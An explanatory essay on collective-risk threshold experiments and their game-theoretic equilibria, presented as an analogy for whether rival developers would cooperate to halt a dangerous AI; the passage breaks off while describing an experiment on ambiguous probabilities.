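# Collective-risk experiments with catastrophic thresholds and what they suggest about halting a dangerous AI

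## The rules of the collective-risk game and its equilibria

A collective-risk game is an experiment in which group members pay into a common pot to avert a loss that would hit them all. If the pot reaches a set amount, everyone keeps the money they did not pay in; otherwise, everyone may lose it. Economists, psychologists and biologists have run such games since 2008, mostly to study cooperation on climate change. The games also bear on whether enough rival companies or states would halt in time if each were running an AI that endangered them all and each stood to lose by halting.

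Nobody can rehearse the decision to halt a dangerous AI at full stakes, but researchers can give people real money and a choice with roughly the same structure, as the climate experiments do. In climate negotiations, each country would rather leave emissions cuts to others, all of them suffer if too few act, and no authority can force them to act. Rival developers deciding whether to halt an AI system, by switching it off or stopping its training, could be in the same position. A player's payment represents what a developer gives up by halting, and the loss of everyone's money represents the disaster. Experimenters can change one condition at a time and count how many groups fail, though the payoffs of a real shutdown may differ a good deal from those in the laboratory.

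### The standard rules

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the usual design in 2008. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about how language models play the game, sets out the same rules. Six players start with 40 units of money each, €40 in the European experiments. In each of ten rounds, the players privately and simultaneously choose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared pot, then see what each of the others paid. Nobody gets a payment back.

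If the pot holds at least €120 (the threshold) after the tenth round, every player takes home whatever they have left. If it holds less, a single random draw decides the outcome for the whole group. With probability p, which researchers call the risk, all six players lose everything they have left, and with probability 1 − p they keep it.

The threshold is half of the €240 that the group holds at the start, so the fair share, an equal split of the threshold, is €20 per player, or €2 a round. A player can contribute up to €40 in total, so three players who gave everything could reach the threshold even if the other three gave nothing.

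Write x for the total that one player pays and X for the total that the group pays. The player's payoff is then:

- 40 − x, if X is 120 or more;
- (1 − p) × (40 − x) on average, if X is less than 120.

Contributions don't reduce the risk unless they reach the threshold, and paying more than the threshold brings no further benefit. A group that narrowly misses the threshold therefore does worse than one that pays nothing. If five players pay €20 and the sixth pays €18 at p = 0.9, the pot holds €118, and the five can expect to keep €2 each, half of the €4 they could have expected if nobody had paid.

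The stakes also shrink as the game goes on, because players who have already paid in a large part of their money have little left to lose (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, 2014). At p = 0.9, a player's expected loss is €36 with €40 left and €18 with €20 left.

Dannenberg and colleagues used a common variant in which a group that misses the threshold is certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used it again in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with $40 per player and a threshold of $120. The expected payoff is the same as in the standard game at p = 0.9, because in both games a player who has contributed x to a group that fails can expect to keep a tenth of 40 − x. Players may still choose differently in the two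 games, because only the standard game gives a failed group a one-in-ten chance of keeping all its remaining money, and a player's attitude to risk can affect whether they gamble on it.

In both experiments the players were strangers. Dannenberg and colleagues recruited 180 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in anonymous groups and earned €15.20 on average. Hurlstone and colleagues gave their players pseudonyms and put privacy blinds between the computers to prevent collusion. Smaller details vary between laboratories. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024), for instance, the game stops as soon as the pot reaches the threshold, so groups rarely overpay.

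### What self-interested players would do

Game theorists begin with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Equilibria are the outcomes that could be stable among players who each look after their own money, but they are not forecasts of what people will do.

Suppose five players have each paid their fair share of €20, so the pot holds €100. If the sixth player also pays €20, the group reaches the threshold and the player keeps €20 for certain. If the sixth player pays nothing, the group fails and the player keeps €40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth €4 on average at p = 0.9, €20 at p = 0.5 and €36 at p = 0.1. The sixth player should therefore pay when the risk is high and does better to let the group fail when it is low. At p = 0.5, the two choices are worth the same on average.

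If nobody else pays, any payment is lost, because one player can put at most €40 towards the €120 target. At p = 0.9, a lone payment of €2 lowers the player's expected payoff from €4 to €3.80. Nobody paying is therefore an equilibrium at any level of risk, even when disaster is nearly certain.

Huynh and colleagues prove that for p below 1, the only other kind of equilibrium is one in which the group pays exactly €120 and no player pays more than €40p. They prove this by considering each possible size of the pot.

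If the pot ends below €120, anyone who paid would have been better off paying nothing, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. A pot above €120 is not an equilibrium either, because payments come in steps of €2 and someone who paid could have kept €2 back without taking the pot below €120. In any other equilibrium in which somebody pays, the pot is therefore exactly €120. A player who pays x towards that pot keeps 40 − x, and paying more would be a waste. Paying any less makes the group fail, in which case the player does best to pay nothing, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. The player therefore has no reason to change as long as 40 − x is at least 40(1 − p), which means x is at most 40p.

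A player who has paid nothing can expect to lose 40p when the group fails, so a player who cares only about their own money would pay no more than that to prevent failure. If all six players pay up to this limit, they raise 240p, which reaches 120 only if p is at least 0.5.

| Risk (p) | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if all pay the fair share | Most that one player would pay (40p) | Most that six would pay (240p) | Can the group reach €120 in equilibrium? |
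|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €36 | €20 | €4 | €24 | No |
| 0.5 | €20 | €20 | €20 | €120 | Only with equal shares |
| 0.75 | €10 | €20 | €30 | €180 | Yes |
| 0.9 | €4 | €20 | €36 | €216 | Yes |

When p = 1, a group that fails is certain to lose everything. A player in such a group is no worse off for having paid, so many failed outcomes with some money in the pot are also equilibria.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, and Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, stated the condition for reaching the threshold before it was fully proved. Dannenberg and colleagues give the matching limit of €36 for the variant where the 90% loss is certain. Huynh and colleagues prove the result for the ten-round game that people actually play, in which players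 can respond to what others have done. A player who pays nothing in every round gets at least 40(1 − p) on average, whatever the others do, so no player can average less than that in equilibrium. This gives the same limit on x. The proof does not show whether the players' plans would still make sense after one of them deviated.

When p is below 0.5, a group does better on average by paying nothing than by reaching the threshold. At p = 0.1, a group in which nobody pays can expect to keep €36 per player, compared with €20 per player for a group that pays its fair shares. No group in the 2008 experiment reached the threshold at that risk, but by this measure they were no worse off for missing it. A low success rate therefore counts as a failure of cooperation only when p is above 0.5.

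These calculations assume that players care only about their average winnings, but many people would rather have a certain €20 than a gamble with a higher average. Economists measure this caution by relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about the average. Huynh and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.1, a player must have a relative risk aversion of at least 0.85 to prefer a certain €20 to a 90% chance of €40. At 1 or above, a player prefers the certain €20 however small the risk, because in this model ending with nothing is infinitely bad. Payments at low risk may therefore come from strong caution and are not necessarily a mistake.

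Above p = 0.5 there are more equilibria, and many of them are unfair. At p = 0.5, the only equilibrium that raises €120 has all six players paying €20. At p = 0.6 the limit rises to €24, so five players can pay €24 each while the sixth pays nothing. At p = 0.9 three players might pay €36 each, a fourth €12, and the last two nothing. Each of the three would keep €4, the same amount they could expect if they paid nothing and the group failed, so they gain nothing by refusing. A higher risk gives players more reason to reach the threshold but also more room to dispute who pays.

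The equilibrium in which the group reaches the threshold is also fragile, because the payments add up to exactly the amount required. Dannenberg and colleagues observe that if one player mistakenly pays €0 in a round where the others expected €2, the others' best response may be to stop paying too. The equilibrium in which nobody pays is not fragile in this way, since one player's stray payment gives the others no reason to follow.

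### Three classic games and where they appear

Writers on climate and AI often describe the problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a game of chicken. The collective-risk game shares features with each of these simpler games, which have different remedies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though all would be better off if all cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual example of two arrested robbers, who can each confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). If only one confesses, that one goes free. Each player's outcomes, from best to worst, are: defect alone, cooperate together, defect together, cooperate alone.

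Players who compare their winnings with those of others in their group are tempted to free-ride in the collective-risk game too. Huynh and colleagues show that, for any p below 1, whoever pays less finishes with more on average. If the group reaches the threshold, the difference between two players' payoffs equals the difference between their payments. If the group misses it, the expected difference is 1 − p times as large.

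Strictly, the standard game is not a prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk. Below p = 0.5, the group does best on average when nobody pays, so cooperating would not make the players better off. Above p = 0.5, the group gains by reaching the threshold, but paying nothing is not always a player's best choice, because a player whose €20 decides whether the group reaches it does better to pay. A known threshold therefore removes the prisoner's dilemma. Dannenberg and colleagues note, citing earlier theoretical work, that the incentive to free-ride can return if players do not know where the threshold lies.

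In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if confident that enough others will, and not otherwise. The best-known example is the stag hunt. The encyclopedia article *Stag hunt* explains that, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect. The stag hunt is the closest match to the collective-risk game at high risk.

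Hilbe and colleagues show the match by reducing the game to two players and one round. Each player starts with €40, the threshold is €40, and the fair share is again €20. At p = 0.9, two players who both pay their fair share keep €20 each, while two who pay nothing can expect €4 each. If only one pays, the group fails, and the payer can expect €2 and the other player €4. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Hilbe and colleagues then model a large population whose members gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. Below p = 0.5, everybody learns to pay nothing. Above it, the population settles either on fair shares or on paying nothing, depending on how many members paid the fair share at the start.

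In this small game, a player earns more on average by paying €20 than by paying nothing if the chance that the partner pays is greater than (1 − p)/p. That chance must exceed one in nine at p = 0.9 and two in three at p = 0.6. The same formula applies to six players who each choose once between €0 and €20, but the relevant chance is then that all five others pay. If the five decide independently, each must be about 64% likely to pay at p = 0.9 and about 92% likely at p = 0.6. Cooperation is easier for real players than these figures suggest, because they can watch one another over ten rounds and make up for a neighbour's shortfall. The calculation still shows why large groups have a harder time. In computer simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, at one intermediate level of risk, groups of 12 typically failed while pairs almost always succeeded.

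Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each player would rather someone else made the sacrifice, but would make it to prevent disaster. *Social Dilemmas*, a teaching text, gives the milder example of a busy parent who is asked to help with refreshments for a school party. The parent would like someone else to do it, but would provide everything alone rather than let the party be cancelled.

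The collective-risk game can turn into a game of chicken near its end. Suppose that p is 0.9 and the pot holds €118 before the last round. Two players have each paid €18 and have €22 left, and the other four will pay no more. One payment of €2 saves the group. If one of the two pays it, that player keeps €20 and the other keeps €22. If both pay, each keeps €20. If neither pays, each can expect €2.20. Each would pay if sure that the other would not, but would prefer that the other pay. Dannenberg and colleagues also point out that late in the game it can be worth paying more than €20 in total if the extra money saves what the group has already put in.

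Hilbe and colleagues limit the comparison by contrasting the collective-risk game with the volunteer's dilemma, a close relative of chicken in which one person's effort is enough for everybody. The volunteer always ends up worse off than the rest, and the players wait to see who gives in first. In the collective-risk game, all six players can contribute the same amount, so they have to settle how much each contributes and when.

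## How the size of the risk affects success

In a 2008 experiment, Milinski and colleagues tested whether people pay more to prevent a disaster when it is more likely. They divided 180 students into 30 groups of six, and ten groups played the standard game at each risk level: 90%, 50% and 10%. Five groups reached the €120 threshold at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), a successful group's payments went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change, while a failed group's payments did nothing for the climate. Players who cared about the climate therefore had a small extra reason to pay, whatever the risk.

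The low success rates at 10% and 50% risk are roughly what we would expect from self-interested players, since groups gained nothing on average by reaching the threshold. The result at 90% is harder to explain, because half the groups failed even though every member would have been better off if each had contributed a fair share.

### Why groups fail at 90%

Most of the failed groups came close. In 2017, two of the 2008 researchers and a colleague ran the 90% game again with 11 groups of students from Kiel and Hamburg. Seven groups reached the threshold, while the other four narrowly missed it and lost their remaining money. The average total across the 11 groups was €119.80, almost exactly the amount required. The standard error of €2.10 implies that a typical group's total was about €7 above or below that average.

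These groups were clearly trying to reach €120, but they left no margin. Even players who want the group to succeed have a reason not to overshoot, and because they cannot talk, they have to guess who will cover a gap in the last round.

On average, about two of the six players free-rode, meaning they paid less than their fair share over the whole game, and together they left the group €14.55 short. The other players paid €15.27 more than their fair shares, which was just about enough to cover the shortfall on average, but not in every group. The groups were also slightly behind schedule. A group paying an even €12 a round passes €80 in round 7, but these groups passed it in round 7.3 on average and had few rounds left to catch up.

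### When a near miss is less dangerous

The 2017 experiment also included two treatments, with 11 groups each, in which the risk fell gradually as the pot grew, unlike in the standard game. The players knew the risk at every possible total.

| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average total | Average take-home pay | Highest possible expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at any total below €120 | 7 of 11 | €119.80 | €12.40 | €20.00 |
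| 90% below €80, then falling steadily to zero at €120 | 1 of 11 | €111.60 | €17.40 | €20.00 |
| Falling steadily from 90% at €0 to zero at €120 | 0 of 11 | about €87 | €16.80 | €20.10 |

Players contributed less when narrowly missing the target was less dangerous, but they took home more. If the aim is to limit warming, a gradual risk made things worse. The researchers treated €120 as equivalent to limiting global warming to 2°C, and by that measure the average totals correspond to 2.0°C, 2.2°C and 2.8°C of warming. If the aim is to balance the cost of prevention against the danger, the groups with a gradual risk did better.

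The researchers also suggested that the three treatments could represent different beliefs about the same danger. If people think they can survive a near miss, they may stop short of the threshold, even if they are wrong about the risk.

When the risk falls gradually, players are also tempted to free-ride again. Suppose the risk falls steadily from the first euro and the group has raised €87 in equal shares. A player who then adds another euro gives up about 75 cents in expected winnings and gets back about 19 cents through the lower risk. The other five players also gain about 19 cents each, so the group benefits but the payer loses. Six self-interested players who each chose once would contribute about €4 each, or €24 in total. The real groups paid more than three times as much, so self-interest explains only part of what they did.

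In the two treatments with a 90% risk below €80, the free-riders' shortfall was almost the same, at €14.55 with the sudden threshold and €15.64 with the gradual one. The other players' extra payments were €15.27 with the sudden threshold but only €7.46 with the gradual one. The sudden threshold therefore seems to have raised contributions mainly among people who were already paying their share.

### When the risk changes midway

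In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the risk rises or falls. They recruited 286 people in Spain, about half of them students, to play online once a day for 28 days. Each day they formed new groups of six and gave every player 100 points. If a group contributed less than 300 points in total, its members risked losing the points they had kept that day, so the fair share was 50 each. Players contributed only once a day, so they could not make up a shortfall later, whereas players in the ten-round game can.

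The risk was 90% for 14 days and then 60% for 14 days in one session, and the order was reversed in the other. Reaching the threshold was worthwhile at both levels. If players contributed equal shares to reach it, each kept 50 points, whereas a player in a group that contributed nothing could expect 40 points at 60% risk and 10 points at 90%.

Players contributed 52.2 points on average when the risk was 90% and 48.0 when it was 60%. This difference of about four points had a large effect on success because the first average was above the fair share and the second was below it. Groups reached the threshold 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% of the time at the lower one.

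When the risk rose, contributions rose immediately. Players contributed an average of 52.3 points on the first day at 90%, about the same as the 51.9 that players in the other session were contributing after two weeks at that risk. When the risk fell, contributions dropped from 51.9 to 49.3 on the first day, still above the 46.7 that players in the other session had been contributing at 60%. They then fell by about a third of a point a day.

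Szekely and colleagues attributed this lag to social norms that had formed while the risk was high. The evidence for the lag was not very strong. The difference between the immediate responses to a rise and a fall in risk just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051), although the trends over the following days did differ. The two sessions also took place in different months and with different people, as well as differing in the order of the risks.

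*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 293 new players recruited from the same Spanish population in June 2020, mainly to see whether the Covid-19 pandemic had made people more cooperative. The overall success rate barely changed, from 62% to 63%, but the lag did not appear again. When the risk fell, contributions immediately dropped to 45.2 points, below the 50.0 that players in the other session had contributed when the risk was 60%.

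The success rates estimated by Vriens and colleagues show how much the results varied between sessions:

| Risk and order | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the first 14 days | 82% | 78% |
| 60% after a fall from 90% | 47% | 31% |
| 60% in the first 14 days | 49% | 62% |
| 90% after a rise from 60% | 67% | 81% |

In all four sessions, groups succeeded more often at the higher risk. Even in 2018, when contributions were slow to fall after the risk dropped, groups succeeded no more often after the drop than groups that had started at 60%. Vriens and colleagues speculate that the pandemic taught people to drop precautions once a danger recedes, but they had no data to test this.

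### What players expected of one another

In both experiments, players reported each day what they thought the others would pay and what they thought the others believed people should pay. Szekely and colleagues used the answers to measure the strength of the social norm. A norm scored highly if the group's members had similar and accurate expectations that allowed only a narrow range of payments. The average score was 0.80 at the higher risk and 0.72 at the lower one, compared with 0.42 for simulated players who answered at random.

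To test whether expectations affect payments, the researchers asked players what they would pay in four hypothetical situations. In 2018, players offered an average of 33.9 points if most of their group paid less than 50 and thought less was enough. They offered 43.6 if most of the others paid at least 50 but did not think people should, and 48.7 if most thought people should but paid less themselves. If most paid at least 50 and thought people should, the average offer was 51.7. Beliefs about what others approve of therefore had a larger effect than beliefs about what others do, even though approval adds nothing to the pot. Vriens and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020.

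About a quarter of the players in 2018 and a third in 2020 paid less when they expected others to pay more. In the 2020 experiment, these players offered about 60 points if they thought others would fall short of what they believed was right, and about 49 if they thought others would pay enough. Such players help a group that is paying too little, but they also keep a generous group from building up a margin.

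### Why models favour high risk and small groups

Experiments last a month at most. Theorists use evolutionary models to ask where behaviour might settle over longer periods if people copy whoever does well. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, imagine a large population whose members meet in random groups of N. Each member either pays a fixed fraction c of their money or pays nothing. If at least M members of a group pay, the group is safe. Otherwise, its members lose their money with probability p.

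A payment changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members also pay. If a share q of the population pays, the chance of this is:

Γ(q) = C(N − 1, M − 1) × q^(M − 1) × (1 − q)^(N − M)

Here C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from N − 1. Paying earns more than not paying when p × Γ(q) is greater than c. This happens when the chance of being decisive exceeds c/p, which Santos and Pacheco call the cost-to-risk ratio. A higher risk lowers the ratio, so people have reason to pay even when they are less likely to be decisive.

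One of their examples has groups of six, of whom three must pay a tenth of their money. The chance of being decisive is never more than about 35%, and it peaks when 40% of the population pays. With fewer payers, one more is unlikely to save the group. With many payers, the group will probably succeed anyway. The formula gives the following results:

| Risk (p) | Share of payers needed for paying to spread | Share at which the population then settles |
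|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.29 | Paying always dies out | None |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% |

A higher risk thus makes cooperation easier to start and leaves more people cooperating, but a population that starts with too few contributors still ends up with none. Santos and Pacheco found that chance can remove this barrier in small populations. In simulations of 50 individuals who occasionally made mistakes or tried something new, most contributed most of the time when the risk was high, regardless of how many contributed at the start.

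Small groups do better because each member's contribution is more likely to decide whether the group reaches the threshold. If half the members must contribute, that chance is at most about 44% in a group of four and 12% in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco therefore suggest that several local climate agreements might work better than a single world summit.

This advice assumes that a group that reaches its own target is safe, whatever happens in other groups. That may not hold for a global danger, because if all groups face the same disaster, one successful local agreement does not protect its members. Cooperating in the example also costs only a tenth of a player's money, while the fair share in the laboratory game is half. If three of six members had to pay half their money, no level of risk would make paying worthwhile in this model, because a 35% chance of being decisive is too small.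 Santos and Pacheco acknowledge that they left out partial payments, as well as reciprocity and punishment, which could help people cooperate.

### When players must pay to learn the risk

*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) points out that most models keep the risk fixed while behaviour changes. Most also assume that players know the risk. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, the risk varies at random between 0 and 1 from game to game. Some players always contribute, some never do, and some pay a fee to learn the current risk and then contribute only if it is at or above a cut-off.

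Information about the risk helps groups succeed when it is cheap and the players who buy it are cautious. If these players contribute whenever the risk is above a cut-off of 0.2, they contribute in most games, and more groups succeed than in a population without them. If the cut-off is 0.6 or 0.8, they mostly learn that the risk is too low for them to contribute, and fewer groups succeed. A higher fee then increases cooperation, because it drives out players who mainly use the information as a reason not to contribute.

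In the version without random changes of strategy, players who check the risk are most likely to take over the population when their cut-off is about 0.5, but cooperation is highest when the cut-off is lower. Zhou and colleagues assume that paying the fee reveals the exact risk. Real estimates of a danger contain errors, and the researchers leave the effect of such errors to future work.

### Whether fear of a large loss is enough

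In every experiment that varied the risk, groups succeeded more often when it was higher, yet roughly a fifth to a half of groups still failed when the risk was 90%. A high risk gives players a reason to want the group to succeed, but knowing the risk doesn't help them predict how much the others will contribute.

Expectations may partly explain why groups facing the same danger differ. In 2018, groups with stronger norms were more likely to reach the threshold. This is a correlation, and the measure of norm strength includes how accurately players predicted one another, which may be easier when everybody pays 50 points. The answers to the hypothetical questions are better evidence that expectations influence payments, because the researchers varied the expectations.

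*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from both 28-day experiments and two experiments on a different game. It estimated how much weight people gave to money, to their own view of what was right, and to their expectations of others. Money carried the least weight, and people's own views tended to carry the most. These results suggest that a calculation of expected losses poorly describes how most players decided. The size of the risk may still have mattered, since a higher risk may change what people consider right.

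The best argument that fear could make people cooperate is that the laboratory losses were small. Even when the risk was 90%, a player's expected loss from failure was less than twice the fair share. In a real catastrophe, the loss could be many times larger than the contribution needed to prevent it. People would then need much less confidence in others to find contributing worthwhile, provided they believed in the danger and one more contribution could still decide the outcome.

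## Uncertainty about where the threshold lies

In the experiments described so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to raise. Countries trying to prevent a climate disaster have no such figure. The tipping point for the polar ice sheets, for instance, may lie anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Barrett (2012) uses this example in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* to argue that not knowing the threshold harms cooperation more than not knowing how bad the disaster would be.

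### Why a known threshold deters free-riding

If countries know the threshold and are doing just enough to stay safe, a country that does slightly less saves a little money but causes the disaster, so it has no reason to free-ride. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, doing slightly less makes disaster only slightly more likely. The country keeps all the money it saves and bears only its share of the added risk.

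Uncertainty about the threshold can restore the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that N countries would each lose X in a disaster, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers the probability of disaster by 1/W, which is worth X/W to the country that makes it and NX/W to all N together. If a unit costs more than X/W but less than NX/W, every country would like all of them to make the effort, but none gains by making it alone.

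Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore lead countries acting together to do more, because they may aim for the top of the range to be certain of safety. A country acting alone may do less, and may behave as if there were no danger. Players in the 2017 experiment with a gradual risk faced a similar problem, since a risk that falls steadily as the pot grows gives the same odds as an unknown threshold somewhere in the range.

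Uncertainty about the size of the loss (impact uncertainty) does not have this effect. As long as countries know the threshold, a country that does slightly less than its share still brings on the whole disaster. It weighs its saving against the average loss instead of a known one, but the game is otherwise the same. Barrett gives the example of the Millennium Bug, where people knew the date on which old software might fail but not how much damage the failures would do. His result assumes that countries care only about averages, though a cautious country would presumably have even more reason to avoid a loss of unknown size.

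Countries that know the threshold still have to settle on the equilibrium in which they all contribute. Barrett argues that treaties are good at this, and illustrates it with the 2008 game at 90% risk. If all six players agree to pay €20 each and one withdraws, the other five can cut their joint payment to €84, which leaves the outsider to pay the missing €36 and keep only €4. Nobody gains by withdrawing, because a player who stays keeps €20. Barrett therefore blames the failures in 2008 mainly on the ban on communication. His example works only if the remaining five can commit to paying exactly €84, an assumption he justifies by the legal principle that states must honour their treaties.

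Countries may not cooperate even when they know the threshold. Effort often brings gradual benefits too, such as slower warming, and a country enjoys these even if it leaves the work to others. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries gain as a group by meeting the threshold if each would lose at least 50 units in the disaster, but an individual country has a reason to do its share only if it would lose at least 421.

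### Unknown losses and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the argument on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1.00. The cheap chips represented ordinary emissions cuts, and the expensive ones removing carbon dioxide from the air. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Each chip paid €0.05 to every player in the group, even if the group missed the threshold.

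The game had a single round. Players first made non-binding announcements of what they thought the group should buy and what they themselves would buy, and then all chose at once. They had practised five times with other partners, and the instructions did not mention the climate. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel at the end to set its value. A group could reach at most 100 with the cheap chips alone, so it always needed some costly ones to be safe.

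| What players did not know | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Even the smallest possible loss was a strong deterrent, because a player who held back a costly chip in a group with exactly 150 would have saved 95 cents and lost at least €10. Two groups failed when both the threshold and the loss were known, each because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

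When players did not know the threshold, they bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of the 20 groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, because their total did not exceed the lowest possible threshold. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it, and all four incurred the loss when the wheel was spun.

### The dividing line

A range of 100 to 200 chips is very wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty groups can cope with by running the same game with narrower ranges around the same average of 150. It compared 300 new students with the earlier groups that had faced a threshold of exactly 150 or a range of 100 to 200.

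The prices in the game show where cooperation should break down. Once the pot is inside the range, a costly chip costs its buyer €1.00, returns €0.05, and reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, W. The buyer therefore gains if:

0.05 + 15/W > 1.00, which means that W is less than about 15.8.

The ten players together receive €0.50 from the chip, and it reduces their joint expected loss by €150 divided by W. The group therefore gains if:

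0.50 + 150/W > 1.00, which means that W is less than 300.

Barrett and Dannenberg derive the same dividing line of 15.8 by dividing the loss by the net cost of a costly chip to its buyer (15/0.95). They express the group's condition as a limit of 400 chips on the top of the range, which gives the same width of 300 when the range starts at 100, the most that cheap chips can raise.

If the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, the group eliminates the danger in one equilibrium and nobody buys anything in another. If the range is between 15.8 and 300 chips wide, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares these incentives with what the groups did.

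| Possible thresholds | Width | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Value to the group | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 if decisive | €150.50 if decisive | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
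| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down once the range of possible thresholds was somewhere between 10 and 20 chips wide, as the calculation predicts. When the range was 140 to 160, no group bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The most any group bought was 139.

The 40% success rate for the range of 145 to 155 understates how well those groups did, because the six that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. Over many spins of the wheel, an average of about six to nine of the ten groups would be safe, which is close to the result with a known threshold. These groups did well even though ten players cannot split 155 chips equally, so some had to buy 16 and others 15.

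The theory was less accurate about how many chips players would buy beyond the dividing line. It predicts that they will buy none, because the pot never enters the range without costly chips, and a cheap chip then costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05. The chance of success collapsed at the line, but groups still bought between 77 and 117 chips on average, and this number fell gradually as the range widened, which the theory does not predict either.

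After the game, players gave the main reason for their choice. When they knew the threshold, 33% said they wanted to make up for others' missing contributions or to be on the safe side. Nobody gave this reason when the range was 100 to 200, and 30% mentioned resignation or distrust instead. Wishful thinking does not seem to have been the cause. In every treatment with an uncertain threshold, players guessed on average that it would be about 150, so they did not expect the wheel to land on a low threshold.

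Better science may do little good until it can locate the threshold very precisely. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised purchases by about half but made no group safe. Hurlstone and colleagues tested warnings that narrow the range during play, and these may also do little good unless they are very precise.

A larger loss would also help, because it moves the dividing line. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the range of 100 to 200 would allow an equilibrium in which the group eliminates the danger. For that range, the loss would have to be at least €95 per player, more than eight times the €11 price of all 20 chips. The experiment shows that cooperation fails under uncertainty when the loss is only slightly larger than the cost of a full contribution, but it does not test a disaster that would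 cost people many times more than preventing it.

### An uncertain threshold compared with none

Players who face an uncertain threshold still contribute more than players who face no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, had ten groups play the game with the same chips and benefits but without the €15 loss. These groups bought 49 chips on average. Groups bought 77 when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150.

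Self-interest does not explain the difference between 49 and 77, because self-interested players would buy nothing in either of the games without a known threshold. Failure to cooperate costs players more when there is a disaster to avoid. Without one, each player ends with €31 if nobody contributes and €35 if all cooperate fully, a difference of €4. With an uncertain threshold, the amounts are €16 and €30, a difference of €14. Players seem to have given some weight to the group's interest, as people often do in a prisoner's dilemma, and the group had more to lose when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no disaster.

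The additional chips brought gradual benefits but barely reduced the risk of the loss. Nine of the ten groups with an uncertain threshold were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance. Only a quarter of the players bought any costly chips, and 2% bought all ten. Barrett and Dannenberg compare the cheap chips to the small emissions cuts that countries have made under the Kyoto Protocol.

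They conclude that countries need to create penalties of their own when fear of the disaster does not deter free-riding. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that have not joined. A country will want to join if it expects others to join and would lose more from the trade restrictions than it saves by free-riding.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

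Players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but the odds for real tipping points are rarely known so precisely. Economists call uncertainty about the odds themselves ambiguity. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) tested its effect on 300 students in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. They used the version of the ten-round game in which missing the threshold always meant a 90% loss, and students could propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds.

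In four of the five treatments, the threshold could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, and a volunteer drew a ball at the end to set it. The researchers used two methods to keep the probabilities unknown. In one treatment, they started with a set of balls in which €120 was the most common value, and each of the 12 people in the room secretly chose a ball to add. In another, a student in a separate room arranged 50 balls on a grid without knowing what they were for. The researchers did not know the resulting probabilities either.

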